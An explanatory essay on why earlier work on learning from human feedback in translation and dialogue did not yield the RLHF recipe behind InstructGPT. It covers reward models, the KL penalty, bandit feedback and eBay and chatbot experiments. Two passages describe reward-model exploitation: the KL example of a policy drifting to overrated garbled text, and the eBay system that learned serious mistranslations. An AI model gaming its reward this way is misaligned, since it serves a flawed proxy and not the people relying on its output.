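# Why learning from human feedback in machine translation and dialogue did not become the recipe for AI assistants

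## What is the assistant recipe, and which of its parts existed before?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a machine-learning model on people's judgements of what it produces. In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a score called the reward, and changes its settings so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A computer can score a game of chess by itself, but no formula measures how good a translation, a summary or a conversational reply is, so researchers ask people and turn their answers into rewards.

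OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT in early 2022 and ChatGPT, which it released that November. Between about 2016 and 2021, other researchers, most of them at universities, had trained translation systems and chatbots on ratings, clicks and users' reactions. They worked on a closely related problem with much of the same mathematics, but the method behind today's assistants came from another line of work, in which paid raters compared the outputs of large language models.

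In the assistant recipe, a developer first pretrains a large language model on text from the internet and fine-tunes it on example answers that people have written. The developer then trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and uses reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly, with a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned version.

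### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the full recipe. The researchers started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Continuing a web page is a different task from following an instruction. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories.

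The human judgements came from about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI and chose with a screening test. Most of the prompts (the text a user types in) came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. The contractors wrote the first prompts themselves, because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3.

Contractors first wrote demonstrations, the answers they would want to see, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This step is known as supervised fine-tuning. The training set held 12,725 prompts, 11,295 from the contractors and 1,430 from customers.

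OpenAI next trained a reward model, with 6 billion parameters, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that contractors would rank higher. For each of 33,207 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the comparisons outnumbered the prompts by about ten to one. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. When more than one did, they agreed about 73% of the time.

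In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a pool of 31,144 customer requests, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model towards higher scores. The model went through 256,000 rounds of this without anyone having to score the answers. For the final version, the researchers also mixed in more training on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered the model's results on several public tests, including French-to-English translation.

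The contractors then compared models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and still preferred it 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A well-chosen prompt improved on plain GPT-3, training on demonstrations improved on the prompt, and reinforcement learning improved on the demonstrations, so the human comparisons used in reinforcement learning accounted for only part of the gain.

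This measure favours the method, since the reward model was trained on the same contractors' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues checked with a separate set of contractors who had supplied no training data. This second group ranked the models in much the same way, though it came from the same two agencies as the first. Both groups were paid workers reading other people's requests, whereas much of the earlier work on translation and dialogue had aimed to learn from the users themselves.

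### Policies, bandit feedback and logs

Both lines of work describe a text-producing model as a policy, which is a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y for a given input x. For a translation system, x is the source sentence and y is a translation, while for a chatbot, x is the conversation so far and y is a reply. The model generates y one token at a time, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

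A translation system is ordinarily trained on references, which are translations written by people, and learns to make them more probable. A user's rating carries less information, because it scores only the translation shown and doesn't indicate what a better one would look like. This is called bandit feedback. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) explains that the name comes from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, since a gambler learns what the lever he pulled paid out and nothing about the other levers. In language, each possible output is a lever, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens with outputs of up to 100 tokens gives 30,000 to the power of 100 of them, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020).

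The last stage of InstructGPT's training is also a bandit problem, and Ouyang and colleagues call it one. The environment presents a prompt, the model gives one response and receives one reward, and the episode ends. The reward now came from a reward model, which can score as many responses as the computer can generate, whereas a customer of a translation service will rate one translation and leave.

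Companies rarely update a live system after each click, because a burst of abusive or mistaken feedback could damage it. Instead, they log inputs, outputs and feedback, and train later. Learning from a fixed log is called offline learning, and the deployed system that produced the logged outputs is called the logging policy. The log covers only the outputs that system showed, and production systems normally show only their most probable output.

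### How a score changes the model

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, turns a single score into a change of the parameters. The model samples an output y, receives its reward r, and updates its parameters θ:

θ ← θ + η · (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable. The step size η is a small constant. The baseline b is a typical reward, such as the average so far, and the sign of the update depends on whether the reward is above or below it. Suppose a five-star scale maps to rewards from 0 to 1, the average is 0.6, and a user gives two stars, which is 0.25. The factor in brackets is then −0.35, so the update makes that translation less probable. Without the baseline, the factor would be +0.25, and the update would make the translation more probable even though the user disliked it. This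 is a policy-gradient update. Kreutzer and colleagues applied one to neural translation in 2017, with simulated ratings.

OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later relative of REINFORCE that limits each update. Once an update has shifted the probability of a sampled token by more than a set fraction (20% for InstructGPT), shifting it further in that direction no longer increases the training objective. A second network, which predicts the expected reward, served as the baseline.

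### How comparisons become rewards

REINFORCE needs a number, and a rater who picks the better of two answers supplies none. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of 1952, bridges the gap. It assigns each output a hidden score r and assumes that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

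If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the formula gives e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, as the probability that a rater chooses the first answer. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of three points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices that raters made. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picked the first answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the second, so training changes the scores more when the rater makes the less probable choice.

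In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and trained a reward model on the choices people made. They compare the model's scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. InstructGPT's researchers set it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

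Translation researchers used the same formula before OpenAI applied it to text. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to people's choices between pairs of translations and used regression to fit a second reward model to five-point ratings.

### How the penalty limits change

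A reward model is reliable only on text resembling what its raters judged. A policy that chases its scores without restraint can wander into odd text that the reward model overrates. The recipe therefore compares the policy π at every step with a reference model ρ, which for InstructGPT is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The training maximises

E[r(x, y)] / c − KL(π, ρ)

Here E[r] is the average reward of the policy's outputs and c is a positive constant. KL(π, ρ), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that are improbable under the reference. Multiplying everything by c gives the form Ouyang and colleagues use, E[r] − c KL(π, ρ). They set c to 0.02 and add a term for the original text.

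Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. Reward alone would push the policy to always answer B. With c = 1, a policy that always answers B gets a reward of 1 but has a divergence of log 5, about 1.61, for a total of −0.61. An unchanged reference gets a reward of 0.2 with no divergence, for a total of 0.2. The best policy is between these two, answering B about 40% of the time for a total of 0.30. In general, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/c) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A larger c keeps the policy closer to the reference. The best policy answers B only 23% of the time at c = 5, but more than 99.9% of the time at c = 0.1.

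If the possible answers also include a garbled one that the reference model would produce one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5, the best policy at c = 1 still produces it only about one time in 9,000. At c = 0.1, the policy produces almost nothing else. The penalty protects against errors in the reward model only if c is large enough for the scale of the rewards, and developers have to find that value by trial and error.

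Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. They credit the penalty to Jaques and colleagues, who used it in 2019 to train chatbots on the reactions of the people talking to them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also credit Jaques and colleagues in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

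### Two lines of work

Manning's *A Tiny History of RLHF*, a textbook chapter, divides the subject into reinforcement learning on preferences up to 2018, its application to language models from 2019 to 2022, and the ChatGPT era since. It deliberately covers only work that led to ChatGPT. The table lists the translation and dialogue experiments alongside that sequence. One entry is the 2016 work of Sokolov and colleagues, who developed bandit learning for translation and other language tasks, for models simpler than neural networks. Another is the work of Hancock and colleagues, who asked people what a chatbot should have said and trained it on the replies.

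| Year | Line | Work | Task and feedback | Parts of the recipe in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Translation | Sokolov and colleagues | Several language tasks; simulated scores | Learning from a score for one output |
| 2017 | Translation | Kreutzer and colleagues | Simulated ratings and comparisons | Supervised start, policy gradient |
| 2018 | Translation | Kreutzer and colleagues | Human ratings and comparisons covering 800 translations | Supervised start, reward model, reinforcement learning |
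| 2019 | Dialogue | Jaques and colleagues | Reactions during conversations | Reinforcement learning, KL penalty |
| 2019 | Dialogue | Hancock and colleagues | Replies that people suggested | Demonstrations |
| 2020 | Translation and dialogue | Kreutzer and colleagues | Overview of learning from logs | Advice to fit a reward model first, then use reinforcement learning |
| 2017 | Towards assistants | Christiano and colleagues | Games and simulated robots; comparisons | Reward model, reinforcement learning |
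| 2019 | Towards assistants | Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing and summarising text; best of four outputs | Pretrained language model, reward model, PPO, KL penalty |
| 2020 | Towards assistants | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries; comparisons | All parts, for one task |
| 2022 | Towards assistants | Ouyang and colleagues | Customers' requests of many kinds; rankings | All parts, for many tasks |

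Of the translation systems in the table, the 2018 one by Kreutzer and colleagues comes closest to the recipe. They started with a supervised model, collected both ratings and comparisons from people, trained reward models on both, and used reinforcement learning against a reward model. They explained that a reward model could supply unlimited feedback, while people could supply only a little. Their system had no general-purpose pretrained language model and no penalty for drift, and it was trained only for translation. It also used human judgements on hundreds of outputs, whereas OpenAI later collected rankings for tens of thousands of prompts.

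OpenAI's researchers knew of this work. Ziegler and colleagues discuss translation and dialogue experiments among their forerunners, and Ouyang and colleagues write that research on RLHF for summaries was "influenced by similar work" in those fields. Mentions in a list of related work are weak evidence of borrowing, but OpenAI's researchers explicitly credit the earlier work for the KL penalty.

Since most of the parts existed separately, and several already worked together in translation, a missing invention cannot be the whole answer. What needs explaining is why the researchers in translation and dialogue did not put the parts together on a large general language model and train it on people's judgements of many kinds of request. There are six candidate explanations:

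1. The starting models were too weak. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that a model already produces now and then, so a poor model gives it little to select from.
2. The ratings were too noisy. Stars from untrained users may have carried too little consistent information, where comparisons by trained raters carried enough.
3. Researchers tried to learn from the logs of deployed systems, which held one output per input and no experiments with alternatives.
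4. Universities could not afford the human judgements or the computing power.
5. Automatic metrics and narrow tasks drew attention elsewhere. BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human reference, gave translation researchers a free reward for a single task.
6. Hostile and careless users made live feedback unsafe to train on.

Several of these could hold at once, and some would reinforce each other. For example, noise does more damage when there are few judgements. Kreutzer and colleagues listed three of them as obstacles in 2020 (noisy feedback, logs without exploration and hostile users), before anyone knew how the comparison with OpenAI's method would turn out. They also noted that starting from a better-trained model needs extra supervision, which reinforcement learning "was supposed to alleviate". OpenAI accepted the need for extra supervision and paid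 contractors to write demonstrations.

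## How did translation systems learn from ratings?

The first of these translation systems learned from simulated ratings. Researchers took sentences that people had already translated, hid those translations from the system, and had a computer score each machine translation by how closely it matched the hidden one. The system received only the score, as if a user had supplied it. These simulations are cheap and easy to repeat, and the field relied on them until 2018, when researchers from eBay and Heidelberg University trained a system on ratings from real customers. The customers' ratings did not improve translation, although simulated ratings had.

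### Scores computed from hidden references

The idea of training translation systems on ratings came from online advertising, where companies learn from users' clicks, a kind of signal called bandit feedback. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) aimed to adapt a translation system to its user in the same way. A user can score a translation quickly, whereas correcting one takes time and professional skill.

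They worked with statistical machine translation, the standard approach before neural networks. A statistical system describes each candidate translation y of a sentence x by a list of numbers φ(x, y), called features, such as how probable the English wording is. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and candidates with higher totals are more probable. Learning means changing the weights w. In each round, the system samples a translation, receives a loss Δ(y) between 0 (perfect) and 1 (worst), and updates the weights:

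w ← w − γ · Δ(y) · (φ(x, y) − E[φ])

Here γ is the step size and E[φ] is the average of the features over the candidates. This update is REINFORCE applied to a statistical system, with a loss instead of a reward and no baseline.

Suppose one feature is the number of words, and the candidates average ten words. A 12-word translation with a loss of 0.8 lowers the weight on length by 1.6γ. An eight-word translation with a loss of 0.3 raises it by 0.6γ, even though the shorter translation was better. This happens because each update moves the weights away from the translation that was rated, unless that translation was perfect. Over the two rounds the weight falls by γ, so the system comes to favour shorter translations, but it takes many rounds to learn reliably from such differences.

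In the experiment, a French-to-English system built on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament had to adapt to news commentary. For each news sentence, it chose among 5,000 candidate translations and received a score based on BLEU. On new sentences, its BLEU rose from 25.79 to 27.05 out of 100, while a system tuned on the news reference translations reached 28.54. Learning from scores alone therefore achieved almost half the gain of tuning on references. The system went through 43,194 sentences 100 times, which required 4.3 million scores. A person would need about 12,000 hours to provide that many ratings at ten seconds each.

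In August 2016, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues conceded in *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* that the method needed too many rounds for real users. They also suspected that people find it harder to score a translation than to pick the better of two, and designed an algorithm that learns from such choices. It draws one translation from the model's usual distribution and another from a reversed distribution, in which the model's least probable translations become the most probable. The weights change only if the simulated user prefers the second translation, which means the model has ranked the pair in the wrong order.

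In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) found that the new algorithm needed 1.2 million comparisons, while the old one needed 3.8 million scores. The new algorithm also ended with a higher BLEU (27.45 against 26.89, from a start of 25.88), and it was the fastest, or tied for fastest, on the other tasks they tried, such as recognising handwritten words. This surprised them, because standard theory favoured a third algorithm. They traced the difference to how much the updates vary from round to round, and updates from comparisons varied least. The third algorithm divides each update by the probability of the sampled translation, so an improbable translation causes a very large update.

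That advantage did not carry over to neural networks. In 2017 Kreutzer and colleagues again started from the parliamentary data and simulated both kinds of feedback. Learning from scores improved translations by as much as 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. Learning from comparisons added at most 1.79 on news and nothing significant on TED talks. A likely reason is that the two translations in a pair could differ very little. Drawing every word of the second translation from the reversed distribution had produced text that was neither fluent nor related to the source, so they reversed the distribution for only one random word.

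The gain of 4.08 points was two-thirds of what the same network gained from training on the news references. About one point of the gain came from subtracting the average score, which is the baseline in REINFORCE. The best news system used about 755,000 scores for some 40,000 sentences, so a real user would have had to judge around 19 translations of each sentence. The system also had to start from a network that could already translate.

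### The 2017 shared task

A live service would rarely translate the same sentence 19 times. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a stricter test set up by Amazon and Heidelberg University. It was a shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same data. Each team's system requested a German product description from Amazon's server, sent back one English translation, and received a score before it could get the next description. There were 1,297,974 descriptions, and the systems had learned to translate mostly from news and parliamentary text.

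The score was again BLEU against a hidden reference. Amazon's editors had written the references to help customers, so they often departed from the German. For example, the reference for "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" (burning time: at least 40 hours) was "40 hour minimum burn time", so a literal translation would have scored poorly. Partly to imitate the noise of real feedback, the organisers had also swapped source and translation for about half of the data, which left some references in badly written English.

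Each system's result was the sum of its scores. A neural system that learned from the feedback scored 237,663, or about 0.18 per description, compared with 222,066 for the same kind of system without learning. A neural system that had trained on the references scored 780,580, so learning from 1.3 million scores closed less than 3% of the gap. This measure puts learners at a disadvantage because it includes the translations they try while still exploring, and the comparison is with a system that had already trained on the references. Another version of the neural learner, which subtracted the average score, reached only 212,703, less than the system without learning, even though the same technique had helped in the earlier experiments. All three statistical learners also scored lower than the statistical system without learning.

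A team from the University of Maryland had the best result, 248,333, with a system that made almost no use of the scores. The team picked the sentences in the general training data that were most similar to the German product descriptions and retrained on those. The teams started from different systems, so the comparison is rough, but choosing suitable training text worked at least as well here as learning from scores.

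### Simulated raters who make mistakes

All these simulations gave the system the exact score that the researchers later used to judge it. Real raters' scores would not match that score so closely. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) tested the effect of coarse, noisy or harsh scores in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*.

Their translator was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads and writes text one word at a time. They trained it on reference translations of TED talks, about 186,000 sentences for German to English and 190,000 for Chinese to English. It then translated about 167,000 sentences from German, or 165,000 from Chinese, once each and received a score for each translation.

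The learning method was a form of actor-critic, in which one network (the actor) translates and a second (the critic) predicts the score. After each word, the critic estimates what score the finished translation will get. The update for word t of a translation with score R is proportional to

(R − V_t) · ∇ log P(word t | earlier words, source)

where V_t is the critic's estimate before that word. With a difficult sentence, the critic might expect only 0.2. A translation that scores 0.3 then becomes more probable, although 0.3 is below the German system's average of 0.38. A running average would have treated the same translation as a failure. An earlier design, whose critic rated every possible next word, did not work, partly because such a critic tends to overrate words that the system has rarely tried.

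With exact scores, average sentence-level BLEU rose by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. One pass of ordinary training on the references for the same sentences added only 0.07 and 0.36. But more than 95% of these sentences had also been in the first round of training, so the gains mainly show improvement on sentences already used to train the system. On new sentences, which the researchers scored with BLEU over the whole test set, learning from scores added 1.82 points for German, and training on references added 1.48. For Chinese, training on references added more, 1.18 points against 0.86.

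The researchers then distorted the scores in three ways:

- **Coarse ratings.** They rounded each score to a few levels. Six levels worked as well as exact scores, and even with two levels the system gained at least a point.
- **Harsh ratings.** They raised each score to a power, which lowers middling scores most. Most settings left at least 90% of the gain. The harshest turned a score of 0.3 into 0.008 and cut the Chinese gain by 35%.
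- **Noisy ratings.** They added random errors modelled on people's ratings of 7,200 translations. In that data, a translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily get a 20 from one person and an 80 from another. Noise at this level removed about 30% of the gain, leaving roughly 2 points for German and 0.75 for Chinese.

Noise did the most harm, yet the system still learned from ratings as erratic as those of real people. This suggests that noisy ratings alone would not have stopped the research. But the simulated errors were random and independent, so they cancelled out over many sentences, and the harsh raters still put translations in the right order. The simulated raters also judged only the translation. A real customer might give one star because a parcel arrived late, and collecting more such ratings does not remove that kind of error.

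### Ratings from eBay's customers

eBay translated the titles of products for customers who searched in other languages. On its Spanish site, a customer who moved the mouse over a title saw the English original and five stars, with an invitation to rate the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, had 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles. Where a title had several ratings, they took the average. Half of the titles had five stars.

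To find out what the stars measured, they asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the translations on the same scale. The experts hardly agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). Fleiss' kappa understates agreement on a star scale because it treats a four and a five as no closer than a one and a five. But the experts' average ratings also did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). For one packet of bean seeds, the customers' average was 1.0 and the experts' was 4.66.

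Three more experts looked at 2,000 of the customers' ratings and said whether they agreed with each one. This task was easier, and the experts' agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.45. A majority of the experts agreed with 42.3% of the ratings, and they tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. Customers had no instructions about what the stars meant, and Kreutzer and colleagues could not tell whether customers were rating the translation, the product, its photograph or the whole purchase. Some customers may have given false ratings on purpose. The titles were also hard to judge because most were strings of keywords, such as "Universal 4in1 Dual USB Car Charger Adapter".

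The researchers then tried to improve a neural system that had trained on 2.7 million English-Spanish sentence pairs, none of them product titles. They could not show customers new translations, so they trained offline on the log, weighting each translation by how far its rating was above or below the average. As a control, they shuffled the ratings among the titles and trained again. In another experiment, they ignored the ratings and trained the system to imitate the logged translations as if people had written them. This combined supervised training with reinforcement learning, with the BLEU score against the logged translation as the reward.

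| Training | What it used from eBay's log | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Nothing | 28.38 |
| Weighting by stars | Translations with their real ratings | 28.19 |
| Weighting by stars | Translations with shuffled ratings | 28.19 |
| Imitation | All translations, no ratings | 34.47 |
| Imitation | Only translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| Imitation | A random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

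Training on the real stars gave the same result as training on shuffled ones, slightly below the untrained baseline. Shuffling keeps the titles, the translations and the number of ratings at each level, and removes only the link between each translation and its rating. If that link had contained useful information, training on the real stars would have worked better.

Imitation, by contrast, added six points without any ratings. Training on only the five-star translations made no significant difference compared with training on a random selection of the same size, so the stars were not much use for picking good examples either. Imitation helped because it taught the baseline the vocabulary of product titles, which it had not been trained on, using translations by eBay's production system, which handled such titles far better. Weighting by stars could not do the same, because it pushed the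 system towards some of the logged translations and away from others.

The weighting method could learn from a fixed log of product titles when the scores were reliable. The researchers tested this on about 62,000 titles that had reference translations, replacing the stars with BLEU scores. Training with these scores raised BLEU from 28.38 to 30.19, while training with shuffled scores gave 28.20. The main problem was therefore the star ratings, which makes the eBay experiment good evidence for the noise explanation, at least for untrained customers and ratings of this type. It is weaker evidence about trained raters, whom Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler used in a controlled comparison of rating formats the same year.

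### A reward model trained on the stars

Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict the star ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the real ratings, while the same kind of model trained to predict BLEU scores reached a correlation of 0.88. Half of the titles had five stars, and the model tended to guess values near the average.

Training against this reward model raised the estimated reward by 1.49 points from 53.93. BLEU barely changed, from 28.38 for the baseline to 28.41, while a standard measure of the editing needed to turn the output into the reference rose from 57.58 to 64.25. The reward model gave high scores to translations with serious mistakes, and the system learned to produce such translations.

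A KL penalty, which this training lacked, would probably have limited the damage, but it could not have improved the system because the reward model had learned so little about what makes a good translation.

### Learning from what customers searched for

eBay's log also held a record of searches. When a customer typed a query in Spanish, the site translated it into English, looked for matching products, and translated their titles into Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, the site stored the query with it. After removing cases where the query translation or the search had probably gone wrong, Kreutzer and colleagues had 164,065 pairs of queries and titles.

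The researchers assumed that a good translation of a product title would contain the words the customer had searched for. One customer searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. The site translated "candado" as "lock", then translated "lock" back as "cerradura", another Spanish word for lock. The translated title therefore contained only one of the customer's two words. Its query recall, the share of query words that appear in the title, was 0.5. In training, each word of a translation earned a reward if it matched or nearly matched a word in the query.

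With this reward alone, the system would have learned to write only query words. The researchers therefore combined it with supervised training on the logged translations, which kept the output close to real titles, much as a KL penalty would. The new system reached a query recall of 68.12%, compared with 45.96% for the baseline and 65.33% for the production system that had produced the logged translations.

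Most of this rise again came from exposure to product titles. A system that only imitated the logged translations already reached 63.21%, so the queries added about five of the 22 points. They raised BLEU only from 34.39 to 34.52. Training rewarded something close to query recall, so higher recall does not prove that the translations were better overall. In one title for a set of make-up brushes, the system learned the customers' word for brushes, "brochas", but translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable institution.

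Still, only the queries improved the system, not the star ratings. Customers had a reason to type queries carefully, since they wanted to find the product, but no similar reason to choose ratings carefully. A query also holds more information than a rating, because it gives some of the Spanish words that belong in the title. A computer can check any new translation against those words, so the queries were closer to partial reference translations than to ratings.

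## How did chatbots learn from the people who talked to them?

A customer who reads a bad translation on a shopping site usually says nothing, but a person talking to a chatbot reacts to every reply. They may laugh, change the subject or ask "What are you talking about?" These reactions took no extra work to collect, and from 2016 several groups tried to train chatbots on them. But the reactions were hard to turn into a reward, since people rarely say outright how good the last reply was.

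Dialogue systems that perform a task had avoided this difficulty, and researchers had used reinforcement learning on them since at least 1997. A system that books train tickets, for example, has only a few possible actions, such as asking for the travel date or confirming the destination. According to *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), the reward in such systems usually depends on how many tasks they complete, which is easy to define. But designers had to write the actions and rewards by hand for each new task, and an open conversation has no task to complete.

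### Rewards written by hand

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) wrote their own rewards for open conversation. They started with a recurrent network trained to continue conversations, using about 80 million examples from film subtitles. Such networks often answer "I don't know", because the phrase is common and fits almost any question. When two chatbots of an earlier design talked to each other, they got stuck repeating "See you later".

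The new reward had three parts. The first, weighted 0.25, favoured replies that were easy to answer. The researchers listed eight dull sentences, such as "I have no idea", and rewarded a reply if the original network assigned those sentences a low probability as answers to it. The second, also weighted 0.25, penalised a chatbot for repeating the meaning of its own previous turn. The third, weighted 0.5, measured coherence by how probable the reply was given the previous turns and how probable the previous turn was given the reply. "I don't know" scores poorly on the second measure of coherence because it gives no clue to what the question was.

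Two copies of the chatbot then talked to each other for up to five turns, and a policy-gradient method made high-scoring replies more probable. Nobody rated anything during training. Afterwards, three judges compared each of 200 simulated conversations with one from the chatbot before this training. They preferred the new chatbot's conversation 72% of the time and the old one's 12% of the time. For single replies, the result was nearly a tie, at 40% to 36%. OpenAI later used pairwise comparisons like these for training, but here they were used only for evaluation.

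The new chatbot could still get caught in longer loops, in which two copies of it kept asking each other's name and age. Li and colleagues accepted that no hand-written formula could cover everything that makes a good conversation, and wrote that "ideally the system would instead receive real rewards from humans".

### Learning from what people say back

Jiwei Li also worked with a group at Facebook on learning from people's comments. The group built on *Dialog-based Language Learning* (2016), which introduced forward prediction, a method that needs no numerical reward. The chatbot answers a question, a teacher comments on the answer, and the chatbot learns to predict the comment. To predict a comment like "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton", the chatbot has to learn which actor appeared in which film.

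Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, tested the method on questions about films. They trained a chatbot on 1,000 questions with known answers, then had it answer 10,000 more. They paid crowd workers, who could see the correct answers, to comment on the chatbot's answers.

When trained on only the first 1,000 answers, the chatbot got 33.3% of new questions right. Telling it which of its 10,000 further answers were correct raised this to 37.5%. Training on the first 1,000 answers and the workers' comments gave 43.1%, and adding the numerical rewards brought only one more percentage point. A comment can contain the right answer, whereas a reward of 0 rules out only one wrong answer.

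Forward prediction could also fail when the chatbot answered nearly every question correctly. It then received almost nothing but praise, and training on that praise taught it to predict the same comment whatever the question. In a simulated version of the task, accuracy swung between 100% and about 30% from one round to the next. Making the chatbot give some random answers, or balancing the positive and negative comments in training, could prevent these drops.

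Small talk, unlike questions about films, has no correct answers, so the chatbot in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) asked its users for better replies. It chose its own replies from about 128,000 sentences that people had written. A second model estimated from the user's latest message whether they were satisfied. If so, that message became an example of how to continue a conversation. If not, the chatbot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?"

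The satisfaction model needed only 1,000 rated examples. It detected dissatisfaction with an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for a method based on the chatbot's uncertainty. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of dissatisfied responses that are detected, and a perfect score is 1.) Uncertainty is an unreliable sign of a bad reply because a chatbot can be uncertain when several replies would be good, or confident in a reply that is wrong.

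The researchers collected 60,000 suggestions from crowd workers. About half were sentences the chatbot could have used word for word, and the rest included instructions such as "answer the question about having children!" To test the chatbot, the researchers showed it 20 candidate replies and had it pick the one a person had given. With 131,000 ordinary training examples, its accuracy was 44.7%. Adding the suggestions and 60,000 messages from satisfied users raised it to 46.3%. With only 20,000 ordinary examples, the same additions raised it from 30.3% to 39.7%.

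Training the chatbot on its own replies, even those the satisfaction model had rated as good, lowered its accuracy from 44.7% to 40.4%. The chatbot had no better system to imitate, as the eBay system did, so Hancock and colleagues used only human-written text as training examples. Their method is therefore a form of supervised fine-tuning in which users supply the demonstrations.

### Rewards from users' reactions

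A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working with Google, used reinforcement learning on real users' reactions. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put over 40 chatbots on a website where people could talk to them about anything. The chatbots were recurrent networks trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. The researchers logged 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) reported that the log had grown to 46,061 pairs, of which they kept 45,179 after removing profanities, one-character messages and invalid input.

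The researchers computed rewards from the text of the log. For sentiment, they used a model that predicts which of 64 emojis would suit a message, and gave each emoji a positive or negative weight. They measured laughter by counting strings such as "ha" and "lol", and engagement by the length of the conversation. Some rewards depended only on the chatbot's words. A reply earned half a point for containing a question word and another half for a question mark, since asking questions is a sign of good listening.

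Users could also vote each reply up or down. In the 2020 work, the researchers computed 30 possible rewards and checked which were higher for upvoted replies. They kept eight, including the user's sentiment and laughter, the chatbot's questions, and two penalties for repetition. They dropped conversation length, which they had used in 2019, because upvoted replies did not score higher on it.

The researchers trained each new chatbot offline, from a log of earlier conversations, so that they could test it before anyone talked to it. They did this partly because users might teach a live chatbot to be offensive. Training offline meant learning about replies that no chatbot in the log had given.

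### Why Q-learning overvalues replies that nobody has tried

The MIT group used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each possible choice. For a chatbot, the choice is the next token, and the estimate is written Q(s, a), where s is the conversation so far and a is the token. The network learns by moving each estimate towards a target:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the conversation after adding the token. The maximum is over all 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The discount γ, which was 0.5 in these experiments, makes later rewards count for less. In principle, Q-learning can learn from choices that another system made, which suits a log from 40 different chatbots.

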